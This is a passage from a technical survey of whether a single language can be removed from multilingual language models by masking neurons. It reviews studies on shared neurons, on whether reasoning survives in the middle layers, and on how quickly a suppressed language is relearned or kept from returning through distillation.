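The grades don't support another possible explanation, that languages the model already handled poorly are more easily disrupted. Japanese had by far the lowest starting grade and the least spillover, an average loss of 0.23 points, while French had the second-highest starting grade and the most spillover, 0.97 points. Japanese had less to lose, but even as a share of the distance to the lowest possible grade, its average loss was 12 percent, compared with 30 percent for French.

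Poor training does seem to have mattered in SmolLM3, a small open model that officially supports six European languages but not Indonesian or Vietnamese. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* found that the neurons shared by Indonesian and Vietnamese make up only a small part of each language's set, but changing them severely damaged both languages. The paper suggests that a language the model learned poorly may depend on very few neurons.

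### Neurons that serve several languages

The newer studies count shared neurons directly. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gurgurov and colleagues assigned 420 neurons to Swedish and 431 to Danish, with 290 on both lists. Dutch had 363 and Afrikaans 455, with 250 on both lists. Switching off the Swedish neurons therefore also switches off two thirds of the Danish ones. Gurgurov and colleagues didn't measure the resulting damage to Danish, but they increased the activation of one language's neurons and tested the model in others. This consistently helped within the Germanic and Romance families, which suggests that the shared neurons help the model with related languages too.

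They also found that Chinese, Hindi and Tibetan have many neurons and share few of them with languages in Latin script. They suggest that complex writing systems need neurons of their own. But Hindi and Tibetan are each the only one of the 21 languages written in its script, so some of the apparent isolation may come from the choice of languages.

Chinese is the clearest case of a language that can't be removed alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, the few neurons that the distribution-aware method classifies as specific to Chinese have little effect on the model's Chinese. Setting the 232 neurons that Chinese shares with Japanese to their averages on other languages raises the Chinese loss by 1.24, but it also raises the Japanese loss by 0.92.

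Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese share another 78 neurons. A common script can't be the reason, because Vietnamese uses Latin letters, but the many Vietnamese words of Chinese origin might be.

French and Spanish look much more separable by this method. They share 129 neurons, 13 percent of the French total and 15 percent of the Spanish, and changing only the unshared neurons is enough to do heavy damage. When the researchers did this for each language and ran the Belebele reading test, average accuracy in the other languages barely changed, and none of them lost more than 2.4 points. This is the best evidence that damage can stay within one language, though it applies only to sets that already exclude the shared neurons.

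Zhang and colleagues switched off each language's shared neurons along with its own and still found little effect on the other languages in their maths problems. They attribute this to a language's shared neurons being spread across many other languages, so that each loses only a small part of its own set. Damage may have been hard to detect with this test because the model had extra training on such problems in all ten languages, and because solving a school maths problem needs only a narrow vocabulary.

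Some kinds of training also make languages share more neurons. Zhang and colleagues trained their model to bring its Chinese and German solutions closer to its English ones. The trained languages lost 37 neurons of their own on average and gained 232 shared ones. The untrained languages changed almost as much, losing 36 and gaining 205. Accuracy also rose. In French, which was not part of the training, it went from 57 to 69 percent. If this holds in general, the better a model transfers skills between languages, the harder it will be to remove a single language.

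Larger models may be harder cases for the same reason, but the studies disagree. Zeng and colleagues report that neuron activity depends less on language as models grow. Tang and colleagues say that neurons in larger models tend to specialise in one language, but their published counts give this little support. The average selected neuron belongs to about 1.5 languages in the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2 and about 1.4 in the 7-billion-weight version, assuming they selected 1 percent of the neurons there too.

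### Where one language ends and another begins

The idea that damage can be confined to one language depends on the model keeping languages apart somewhere, usually thought to be in its first and last layers. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, dispute that the separation is limited to those layers in Llama 3.2 1B, a model with 16 layers. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and averaged the model's vectors over the tokens of each sentence. Then they computed the centre of each language's sentences in every layer. In each of the first, eighth and last layers, 98 to 99 percent of the sentences were closest to the centre of their own language. If the middle layers ignored language, the three versions of a sentence would be equally far from any given centre.

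This means that a mask on LAPE neurons, which are scarce in the middle layers of most models, probably leaves a good deal of information about each language in place. But it doesn't show that the model uses that information, because sentences in different languages consist of different tokens, and some of that difference might persist through the layers.

In the same experiment, Spanish and Portuguese lay close together and French lay further away. Martins and Dunn also collected 70 strings that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" (this document will be published this week). In most layers these strings lay between the two languages, closer to Portuguese at first and closer to Spanish from the fourth layer on.

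Such sentences limit how selective any removal could be, because a model that can still write Portuguese can write this one, and so can still write some correct Spanish. Martins and Dunn cite an estimate that up to 85 percent of Spanish and Portuguese words are cognates (words with a common origin), so there is a lot of vocabulary that a model couldn't lose in one language while keeping it in the other.

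### The special case of English

LAPE assigns very few neurons to English in English-dominated models, and switching them off does almost nothing. One explanation is that the method overlooks English neurons whose values are mostly negative. The distribution-aware paper compares the two methods in five models. The table shows how much the loss on English text rises when the English neurons take their average values on other languages:

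| Model | LAPE neurons | Distribution-aware neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.004 | 1.47 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.23 | 1.49 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.004 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.004 | 0.56 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.004 | 1.84 |

LAPE's English neurons matter as little in Aya-23, which was built to handle many languages, as they do in Llama. So the failure isn't limited to models in which English dominates.

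In Llama-3.1-8B, setting the same English neurons to zero did almost no damage, so much of the effect in the table may come from steering the model away from English rather than removing its knowledge of the language. The last column is therefore weak evidence that English is as removable as any other language.

The other explanation, from Zhang and colleagues, is that English relies on general neurons, which serve nearly all the languages. Tang and colleagues have indirect evidence for such a central role. They shifted each sentence's vector from the centre of its own language to the centre of another:

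ĥ = h − vₖ + v_c

Here h is the vector of a sentence in language k, and vₖ and v_c are the average vectors of language k and of the candidate central language c. They then measured how similar the shifted vector was to the vector of the same sentence in language c. In the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2, the match was clearly best with English as c. In the largest BLOOM, whose training text is only a third English, several languages matched well, including English and Chinese.

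The neuron counts differ in the same way. In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2, LAPE finds 95 neurons for English and 582 for Japanese, the language with the next fewest. In a BLOOM model of similar size, English still has the fewest, but by a small margin: 445, compared with 551 for Vietnamese, 653 for Chinese and 680 for French. In Zeng and colleagues' matrix, BLOOM's English also responds to the loss of its neurons much as French and Spanish do.

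Which languages share neurons with English also depends on the training mix. In Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3, English shares neurons most often with French and Spanish together. In Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model, English shares neurons most often with Chinese, and 64 percent of its neurons are shared, compared with 29 percent in Llama.

The dominant language is therefore probably the hardest one to remove with a mask. If English is dominant, a mask that spares the general neurons leaves most of the model's English processing intact, while one that includes them is likely to damage every language that depends on English inside the model. CRANE's English mask fits this expectation, since it also lowered the Chinese and Vietnamese scores. English might be no harder to isolate than French in a model with a more even mix of languages, such as BLOOM, but nobody has yet damaged BLOOM's English enough to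 test this.

### What a fair test must report

Several studies summarize the whole matrix in one number. The distribution-aware paper divides the average rise in loss on the target languages by the average rise on the others. For its single-language neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio is 1.20 divided by 0.006, or about 200.

A ratio like this can hide severe damage to a related language. Suppose switching off the Spanish neurons raises the loss by 1.2 in Spanish, by 0.6 in Portuguese and not at all in five other languages. The average rise outside Spanish is 0.1, so selectivity is 12, even though the loss rose half as much in Portuguese as in Spanish. A fair report gives every cell of the matrix as a number and identifies the worst-affected language other than the target. The tests also have to include the target's closest relatives, because without Portuguese the same mask would look perfectly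 selective.

The ratio also doesn't measure how much the mask damaged the target. The 989 neurons that LAPE and the distribution-aware method both select in this model also have a selectivity of about 200, but switching them off raises the target's loss by only 0.27. The ratio should be reported with the increase in the target's loss and the number of neurons in each set.

The random control has to match the mask closely. For the distribution-aware neurons, the researchers drew the same number of random neurons from the same layers and moved each by as many standard deviations as its counterpart. The loss rose by 0.013 on both the target language and the others, so the control was not selective. This rules out the size of the shift as the cause of the damage. The matrix already contains the stricter control, which uses neurons selected for a different language.

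The test has to include written answers in every language. Tang and colleagues' masks looked selective when measured by perplexity, but using the same kind of mask to switch off the French neurons lowered the grade for Spanish answers by more than a point.

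## Does the model's reasoning survive?

The model's reasoning mostly survives, but this depends on which layers the switched-off neurons are in. In the clearest test, a Mistral model lost almost a third of its score on maths problems in five languages but solved as many as before in English. When the researchers instead switched off neurons in the middle layers, performance in English also fell, even though they had selected those neurons for other languages.

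### Reading, solving and writing

In the usual explanation, the model's early layers convert text from any language into a common form, the middle layers solve the task in that form, and the last layers convert the result back into the language of the question.

Zhao and colleagues based their version on tokens decoded from inside the model. A model normally converts only its final vector into token probabilities, but a researcher can apply the same conversion after any layer and see which tokens come out. When they did this with non-English questions, most of the tokens were non-English in the early layers, English in the middle layers, and non-English again towards the end.

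In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue compared the vectors without converting them into tokens. Suppose the vector for an English question about the capital of France is nearest to those for questions about other capitals. If the Japanese version has the same neighbours among the Japanese questions, the model has arranged the two languages by meaning in the same way. The researchers counted how many of the five nearest neighbours matched. In LLaMA3-8B, English matched each of four other languages best in the middle layers.

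### Is the middle English or neutral?

Researchers disagree about what the common form is. Zhao and colleagues think the model translates the question into English and reasons in English. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites work by Wendler, Schut, Lindsey and their colleagues that also finds English inside models when neither the question nor the answer is in English. Others think the middle layers hold concepts that belong to no language. As Martins and Dunn describe this view, the concepts lie close to English only because English dominated the training text.

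Decoded English tokens are weak evidence that a model reasons in English. Decoding has to produce some token, so it will turn a language-neutral vector for "water" into the nearest word for water, which will often be the English one if the model was trained mostly on English. The title *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) refers to this concern.

The decoded language isn't always English, either. Zhao and colleagues found that Chinese dominated the middle layers of Chinese Llama, a LLaMA model with extra training on Chinese, whatever the language of the question. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reports a more mixed result for a model that takes audio input. With clips and prompts entirely in English, 52.6 percent of the top tokens from its middle layers were English and 38.5 percent were Chinese. The idea of music appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian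 at once, which is hard to explain if the model reasons only in English.

*Shared Doubt* (2026) says that there is no consensus, and cites a 2025 study by Shani and Basirat that found no consistently dominant language in the middle layers. "Neutral" may also be too strong a word. Martins and Dunn trained a classifier to tell some 200 languages apart using the vectors of Llama 3.2 1B. It scored 0.91 out of 1 on the first layer and at least 0.88 on every other, so the middle layers still carry plenty of information about the text's language.

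Languages also differ in how far they converge. In Tezuka and Inoue's experiment, Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout the model, while Japanese and Korean remained somewhat separate from the other languages even in the middle layers. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) looked for the weights that matter most for maths in each language. These sets of weights overlapped only partly, with the most overlap in the intermediate layers. The Hindi set overlapped less with the English set than the sets for better-resourced languages did. A model may therefore rely more on language-specific weights for maths in Hindi than for maths in French.

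Whether the model's middle layers reason in English or in a language-neutral form matters mainly when English is the language being removed. If they reason in English, removing it would destroy reasoning in every language, but if they are neutral, removal might be possible in principle. In either case, reasoning should survive the removal of any other language as long as the neurons shared across languages stay on.

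### Maths problems with different layers switched off

Zhao and colleagues tested this prediction on MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems in several languages. They used PLND to select neurons for German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. In Vicuna, they counted the first 8 of the 32 layers as early and the last 2 as late. In Mistral, they counted the first 6 as early and the last 3 as late.

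They then switched off one language's neurons in some of these layers and tested the model in that language and in English. The target score in the table is the average over the five languages, each tested with its own neurons off. The English score is the average over five English tests, one with each language's neurons off.

| Neurons off | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, target | Mistral, English | Mistral, target |
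|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 13.1 | 46.0 | 26.3 |
| Random, all layers | 19.6 | 12.5 | 45.2 | 26.8 |
| Random, middle layers | 18.4 | 12.2 | 39.2 | 24.0 |
| Selected, middle layers | 7.2 | 3.4 | 38.2 | 18.4 |
| Selected, early and late layers | 18.1 | 8.3 | 44.0 | 18.1 |
| Selected, all except middle attention | 19.0 | 7.8 | 46.2 | 18.3 |

The last row is the best evidence that reasoning can survive the loss of a language. Mistral's English score barely changed (+0.2), while the target languages lost 8.0 points. German fell from 21.2 to 9.6, and Chinese from 31.6 to 18.8. No single mask moved the English score by more than 2.4 points, or six problems, so Mistral can solve these problems in English about as well without the masked neurons.

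Switching off the selected neurons in the middle layers gave the opposite result. Vicuna lost 13.2 points in English and 9.8 in the target languages. It solved 51 of the 250 English problems when intact and about 18 with these masks, although Zhao and colleagues had selected none of the neurons for English. So some neurons that PLND, which doesn't compare languages, labels as German or French are also needed for English.

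The evidence from Mistral's middle layers is weaker. Mistral's English score fell by 7.8 points with the selected neurons off and by 6.8 with random middle-layer neurons off, so these layers may just be fragile. The score in the target languages did fall more with the selected neurons off, by 7.9 points compared with 2.3 for the random ones.

The middle-layer neurons that harm reasoning when switched off are probably in attention. The last two rows of the table differ only in whether the selected neurons in the middle feed-forward layers are on or off, and their results are almost the same. LAPE and most other methods select only feed-forward neurons, so their masks would be less likely to harm reasoning in this way.

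### Reading and knowledge

The same researchers ran similar tests of reading and knowledge. They tested reading in German, Chinese and Spanish with XQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. They tested knowledge with X-CSQA, a set of commonsense questions, in the same five languages as the maths problems.

| Test | Selected neurons off | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, target | Mistral, English | Mistral, target |
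|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | None | 57.5 | 53.9 | 57.1 | 55.6 |
| Reading | Early layers | 56.5 | 46.0 | 56.2 | 48.3 |
| Reading | Middle layers | 40.9 | 38.6 | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| Reading | Late layers | 57.9 | 52.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Knowledge | None | 57.8 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 37.5 |
| Knowledge | Middle attention | 33.7 | 30.3 | 51.2 | 28.9 |
| Knowledge | Middle feed-forward | 57.5 | 37.5 | 61.2 | 35.1 |

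The reading results fit the three-stage account well. Switching off neurons in the early layers harmed reading in the target language but barely affected reading in English, while switching off neurons in the late layers had little effect on reading in either language.

Zhao and colleagues chose where the early layers end by trying several boundaries on the Chinese reading test and keeping the one that best separated Chinese from English. Vicuna's Chinese score fell by 10.6 points with a boundary after layer 8, but by only 0.4 with one after layer 6. The Chinese result is therefore not independent confirmation. The German result is better evidence, because the German score fell by a similar amount (9.6 points) with a boundary chosen for Chinese.

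On the knowledge test, the feed-forward masks lowered scores by only about 2 points in the target languages and by half a point or less in English. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the feed-forward layers supply knowledge from many languages. The small drop is clearer evidence that nearly all the knowledge this test measures remained available, even in the target language.

The attention masks did far more harm, and most of it was in English. Switching off Vicuna's Spanish attention neurons cut its English score from 57.8 to 20.4 and its Spanish score from 44.3 to 25.0. Commonsense questions need little step-by-step reasoning, so these neurons must do more than support reasoning, contrary to what the researchers' account suggests. Attention moves information between words, and a model probably needs that for almost any question.

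### What a wrong answer in German can mean

To solve a German problem, the model has to read it, work out the answer and write the answer down. Suppose an intact model succeeds at these steps 95, 50 and 95 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, it gets 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.95, or 45 percent, of the problems right. A mask that lowers reading to 60 percent cuts the score to about 29 percent. A mask that lowers writing to 60 percent gives the same score, and so does one that leaves German intact but lowers problem-solving to 32 percent.

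A model's ability to write is also hard to separate from its ability to solve problems. Zhao and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, so a model writes out its working and builds each step on what it has already written. If it garbles a number word in the second sentence, the third may be wrong even though the model can still do the arithmetic.

Mixing languages within a problem would help to separate the steps:

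| Language of the problem | Language of the working and answer | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | Solving |
| German | English | Reading German, solving |
| English | German | Solving, writing German |
| German | German | All three |

A model with its German neurons off has trouble reading German if it passes the first test but fails the second, and trouble writing German if it passes the first two but fails the third. The layer-by-layer experiments compare only the first and last tests, because the researchers translated the whole prompt into the language of the problem. They therefore show that English reasoning survived, but not why the German scores fell.

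### Neurons that carry text into the shared form

Tezuka and Inoue tried to break the path into the middle layers directly, by switching off the Type-1 neurons, which lead into the shared form. To find these neurons, and the Type-2 neurons that lead back out, they scored each candidate by the average, over many sentences, of

similarity(h + av, C) − similarity(h, C)

Here h is the vector just before the feed-forward layer adds to it, a is the neuron's value and v is its output vector. C is the centre of the region h should reach. For Type-1 neurons, C is the average of the vectors for matching sentences in English and the other language.

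For example, if h = (1, 1) and the centre lies in the direction (1, 0), their cosine similarity is 0.707. A neuron that adds (1, 0) changes h to (2, 1) and raises the similarity to 0.894, so its score for this sentence is 0.187.

The researchers switched off the 1,000 highest-scoring Type-1 neurons, 0.2 percent of the total in LLaMA3-8B. Afterwards, the vectors of a sentence and its translation were hardly more alike than those of two unrelated sentences, at least for Japanese and Korean. The researchers then asked the model short factual questions, keeping only those it had originally answered fairly well. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1:

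| Language | Intact score | Change, Type-1 neurons off | Change, random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |

Tezuka and Inoue conclude that these neurons are critical for reasoning. They report similar results on MMLU-ProX, a harder multilingual exam. But Dutch and Italian lost the most by far, which is the reverse of what their hypothesis would suggest. Japanese and Korean are furthest from the shared region, so blocking access to it should hurt them most.

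One explanation is that the Dutch and Italian neurons are not very specific to either language. Their activity hardly depends on the language of the text, and of all the neurons on either list, 75 percent are on both. Switching them off may damage the model's general ability to answer questions, including in English. The main comparison has no English scores, so it can't rule this out. The same intervention also produced gibberish, which would score near zero even if the model had found the right fact.

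Type-2 neurons are more closely tied to particular languages. Tezuka and Inoue think some of the language-specific neurons in earlier studies are very likely type-2. If they are right, switching off those neurons mostly keeps the model's representations from leaving the shared region, and the model could still understand and solve a problem that it can no longer answer in that language.

### Knowledge that stays reachable through another language

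Removing Danish from a model might also remove information about Denmark. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to a culture and not just to its language. They applied the LAPE formula to six cultures, using 10 million tokens of proverbs, survey statements, social norms and other culturally specific text for each. They also ran ordinary LAPE on Wikipedia text in the matching languages. They called a neuron a pure culture neuron if LAPE selected it for a culture but not for that culture's language.

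On average across four models, 56.7 percent of the culture neurons were pure, meaning they were not also language neurons. Switching off all of a culture's neurons raised perplexity mainly on that culture's text. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off only the pure ones had about 76 percent of that effect. So switching off the Danish language neurons would leave most of the Danish culture neurons active, and perhaps much of the knowledge they help with.

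The language and culture neurons may be less separate than they appear. Wikipedia has a narrow style, so a neuron that responds to informal Danish could be missing from the language list and appear on the culture list. A neuron that narrowly misses LAPE's cut-off would also be counted as a pure culture neuron. Namazifard and Galke measured only perplexity, which can't show whether a model with its Danish-language neurons switched off could still answer questions about Danish customs in English.

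The evidence that general knowledge survives is more direct. Switching off the German neurons in the middle feed-forward layers did not change Vicuna's English score on the commonsense questions. But a model can learn that kind of knowledge from text in any language.

Facts that the model learned in only one language are a harder case. Xiang and colleagues trained a model on invented facts in Turkish, and it could recall few of them in English. Removing Turkish from such a model might leave the facts in its weights but make most of them impossible to recall. A good test would prompt the model in another language for facts it learned mainly in the removed language.

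### Subtracting language from the middle layers

If language and reasoning are separate in the middle layers, removing the language signal there should leave reasoning intact. It might even help. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, a different group from the one that developed PLND, tested this in ten models. They didn't remove any one language. At each layer they averaged the model's vectors for each of 11 languages and found the directions in which these averages differ. They then subtracted part of each vector's component along those directions:

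ĥ = h − λUUᵀh

The columns of U are the language directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and λ sets how much to remove. If the only language direction is (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4) with λ = 1 and (2.1, 4) with λ = 0.3. In later layers, the component along the language directions was amplified so that the model would still answer in the right language.

Average accuracy rose in all ten models on the maths problems, by 0.5 to 3.5 points, and also on a commonsense test and a set of exam questions. When the researchers removed more of the component, the models increasingly answered in English. The vectors of the other languages also moved towards the English ones, even the Chinese vectors in Qwen, a model trained heavily on Chinese. This gives some support to the idea that the models' middle layers use English-like representations.

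Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give reasons to doubt that the models reasoned better. They found that the code published with the earlier study chooses the intervention strength separately for each language, based on the scores each strength produces. On 250 problems, the best of many settings will often beat the intact model by a point or two through luck alone. Punglia and colleagues stress that their finding is about the public code, which may not be how the earlier study got its numbers.

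They also ran their own tests on Qwen2.5-7B, using the same procedure for every language. Besides accuracy, they measured how often the model answered in the language of the problem, and how often it did both:

| Setting | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Highest accuracy | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| Highest joint accuracy | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

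Only 12 of the 37 settings the researchers tried raised accuracy, and only three raised joint accuracy. The best of these removed a single direction and gained 1.6 points, a result the researchers say needs confirming on other problems. Part of the gain in accuracy could come from the 512-token limit on answers. The intact model reached that limit in 79 percent of its Telugu answers, and an answer that switches to English usually needs fewer tokens.

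Changing the prompt can produce similar gains without directly editing the model's activations. Punglia and colleagues kept each problem in its original language but put the worked examples and the cue for the answer in English. The accuracy of GLM-Z1, another Chinese model, rose by 6.5 points, but the share of answers in the right language fell by 77 points. When they also told the model to answer in the problem's language, its accuracy was still 3.9 points above the original, and 97 percent of its answers were in the right language.

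The subtraction doesn't remove all information about language, either. In three of four models, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the original vectors fell from 100 percent to between 24 and 36 percent on the edited ones at the layer tested. But a new classifier, trained on the edited vectors, identified the language over 99 percent of the time. The edit had changed how the vectors encoded the language, so the first classifier often could not identify it. Any experiment that checks for a language with a fixed test could miss remaining information in the same way.

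An answer in the wrong language can still show that the model's reasoning survived. In the setting with the highest accuracy, 19.4 percent of all answers were in the wrong language, and 11.9 percent of all answers were in the wrong language but correct. So about 61 percent of the wrong-language answers were correct, compared with 67 percent of the answers in the right language. The comparison is rough, because the model may have switched away from some languages more often than others. The edit also applied only while the model read the prompt, so it never directly impaired the model's writing. Still, the model must have understood and solved most of those problems before answering in another language.

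## How easily does the language come back?

A switched-off language probably comes back easily, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that involved deleting a language's neurons and then retraining the model on that language. The nearest evidence comes from models that lost a different ability, such as recognising place names, or lost a language by another method.

How easily the language returns also depends on how it is restored. Lifting the mask restores it completely and at once, because masking never changed the weights. This is true of any mask, however much damage it did, so recovery by unmasking doesn't show how deep the loss was. Retraining is the way to test whether the language was removed or only suppressed. Setting the neurons' weights to zero prevents recovery by unmasking for anyone without a copy of the original model. The language can then return only if training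 rebuilds it in the remaining parts of the model, or if the prompt supplies enough of it.

### Compensation without training

Some recovery happens as soon as a component is switched off, before any further training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined this in several models, including a 7-billion-weight LLaMA, by switching off a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Some neurons in the last feed-forward layer then changed their output, which made up for part of the loss.

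The paper calls one mechanism anti-erasure. Some neurons in late layers normally lower the score of the token the head boosts, and they lower it less when the head is off. Suppose the head adds 4 to the score of the right token and a neuron then takes away 1.5. If the neuron takes away only 0.5 once the head is off, the score falls by 3 instead of 4. About 60 percent of the neurons in the layer hardly changed, but the other 40 percent changed at least a little, which suggests anti-erasure isn't the only mechanism.

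If the rest of the model also compensates when language-specific neurons are masked, researchers measure only the damage that remains afterward. A small rise in perplexity would then be weak evidence that the masked neurons did little. But the experiment studied attention heads and did not involve languages, so the size of the effect for a language mask is unknown.

### Deleting neurons and retraining

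Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, did delete neurons and retrain, although their target was place names. They trained three small models for three epochs (passes through the training data) to mark the names of people, places and organisations in text. Then they ranked the neurons by how far each one's average value on place names differed from its averages on other kinds of words. They set the weights of the top half to zero and trained the models on the same task again. (Their "neurons" seem to be entries in each layer's output vector, not feed-forward units.)

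The table shows results for two of the models, with a random control for one of them. The score is F1, which combines the share of names marked by the model that are correct with the share of real names that it finds.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After deletion | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
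| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all its performance and regained almost all of it within two epochs. Lo and colleagues conclude that models can quickly recover a concept after losing its neurons, and that they recover more slowly after random neurons are deleted.

The DistilGPT2 results don't support the second conclusion well. Deleting random neurons did far more damage than deleting the place-name neurons, so the model had more performance to regain. The DistilBERT result is more impressive, but DistilBERT had needed only three epochs to learn the task originally, so two epochs of retraining is not clearly faster than learning it afresh. To show that some of the ability survived, the researchers would have needed to compare the retrained model with one that had also lost half its neurons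 but had never learned the task.

When the ability returned, it shifted toward earlier layers. Before deletion, the last layer of DistilBERT held 22 percent of the neurons that responded strongly to place names, more than any other layer. After retraining it held 9 percent, and the largest share, 20 percent, was two layers earlier. The neurons that took over had often responded to something similar before. One of them originally responded most to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs its strongest words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight epochs "Bronze" was back among them, so the neuron had come to respond to both the old and new kinds of words. Lo and colleagues caution that the link between a neuron's old and new roles is loose.

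A language might return in the same way. If someone deleted a model's Spanish neurons and retrained it on Spanish, the neurons that already respond to Portuguese and French could plausibly take over. The new Spanish neurons would not be on the old list, so switching Spanish off again would require a new search. The model would also keep more of its neurons than DistilBERT did, because most language masks cover a few percent of the neurons or less.

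### Suppressing Korean and teaching it again

Lee and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment on relearning a language. They trained a bilingual model to imitate one that had never learned Korean, and it still relearned Korean faster than the imitated model learned it. Because people who want to remove a language rarely have such a model to imitate, Lee and colleagues also suppressed Korean in the same 100-million-weight model with three standard unlearning methods and measured how fast the language came back.

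The simplest method, gradient difference, trains the model to minimise

English loss − Korean loss

which makes its Korean predictions worse while keeping its English ones good. Maximum entropy instead trains the model to give every token in the vocabulary the same probability whenever the text is Korean. Representation misdirection, or RMU, works on the model's internal vectors. On Korean text it pushes them in a random direction, and on English text it keeps them close to their original values.

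Lee and colleagues tried each method at eight learning rates, which set how much the weights change at each step. The table gives the losses on held-out text at the highest rate for the first two methods, and at the lowest and highest rates for RMU.

| Method | Korean loss | English loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.47 | 4.94 |
| Gradient difference | 35.13 | 5.08 |
| Maximum entropy | 12.38 | 4.99 |
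| RMU, lowest rate | 7.27 | 5.46 |
| RMU, highest rate | 11.28 | 9.85 |

The first two methods ruined the model's Korean predictions and barely affected its English, whereas RMU damaged both. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary gives a loss of about 12.5, so after maximum entropy the model was doing little more than guessing. After gradient difference it did far worse than guessing, which is possible only if it put nearly all the probability on wrong tokens. The model has to tell Korean from English to do this, but it can keep what it knows about Korean.

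The researchers then trained each suppressed model on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, which is less than 1 percent of the Korean text in its original training. Because a badly chosen learning rate can make any model seem slow to learn, they repeated the training at ten rates and compared the best result at each point. As a control, they ran the same 500 steps on a model of the same design that had been trained only on English.

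All three suppressed models regained Korean much faster than the English-only control, and even a loss of 35 gave no lasting protection. This is probably because suppression had changed very little inside the models. According to Lee and colleagues, these methods need labelled text amounting to less than 0.01 percent of the original training data. An intervention that small is unlikely to have removed what the model learned from a billion tokens of Korean. Blocking the path from that knowledge to the output is enough to suppress the language, and the model can relearn it by reopening that path.

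Deleting neurons is different because it destroys some of the weights. But it leaves attention, the vocabulary and most of the neurons unchanged, and in Llama-3.1-8B a LAPE mask misses nearly 2,000 neurons that matter to the target languages. A model would therefore probably relearn a language afterwards faster than a model that never had it would learn it.

### Copying the suppressed model into a fresh network

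Lee and colleagues found a way to make the removal of Korean harder to reverse. They trained a new network of the same design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the suppressed model's output probabilities on the original English and Korean text. This procedure, called distillation, took as many updates as the original training. The new network behaved like the suppressed model but relearned Korean far more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as the model that had only learned English.

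This happens because the new network receives only the old model's outputs, not its weights. Given Korean text, the maximum-entropy model assigns nearly the same probability to every possible next token. A network that copies those probabilities learns nothing about which Korean word follows which, so the knowledge left in the old weights does not transfer to it.

This works only if the outputs contain no useful information. In a parallel experiment, the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction. RMU did this poorly. It left the model with 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8 percent on multiplication and division, compared with 80 and 1.3 percent for maximum entropy. The network trained on the RMU model's outputs was also less resistant to relearning.

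A neuron mask could replace the unlearning method here, but many masks would leave some of the language for a new network to copy. In BLOOM, switching off the French neurons raised French perplexity by only 20 percent, so a network that copied the masked model would probably learn most of its French. Even a mask that causes a high loss might not prevent this. If it lowers the scores of all Spanish words equally, their ranking stays the same, and a new network could learn Spanish from the small probabilities that remain.

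Distillation into a fresh network also costs about as much as training the model again. Lee and colleagues reduced the cost by damaging the suppressed model instead of starting from random weights:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is the suppressed model's weights and N is random noise. α sets the amount of damage, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.212, so most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights. Distillation then repairs the model's English. Resistance to relearning Korean rose roughly in line with α, as did the computing needed for the repair. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained without the unwanted data, using 60 to 80 percent as much computing.

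The method was harder to apply to a larger model. The researchers tried to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-weight model from Google, and then repaired the model by training it on 300 million tokens, 0.015 percent of the amount of text it was originally trained on. With α at 0.25, the model's score on a general exam fell from 55 to 49 percent. With α at 0.6, the value that had worked for Korean, it scored 25 percent, no better than guessing. The researchers expect that a company with the full training data could repair the damage.

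### Traces of a forgotten language in speech models

Lee and colleagues suppressed Korean with brief training. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied a slower loss, in which a second language overwrites the first. They wanted their models to imitate people adopted by families abroad as small children, who can no longer understand their birth language but relearn its sounds faster than others do. The models turn speech into text and have about 109 million weights, with 12 encoder layers that process the sound and 6 decoder layers that write the words.

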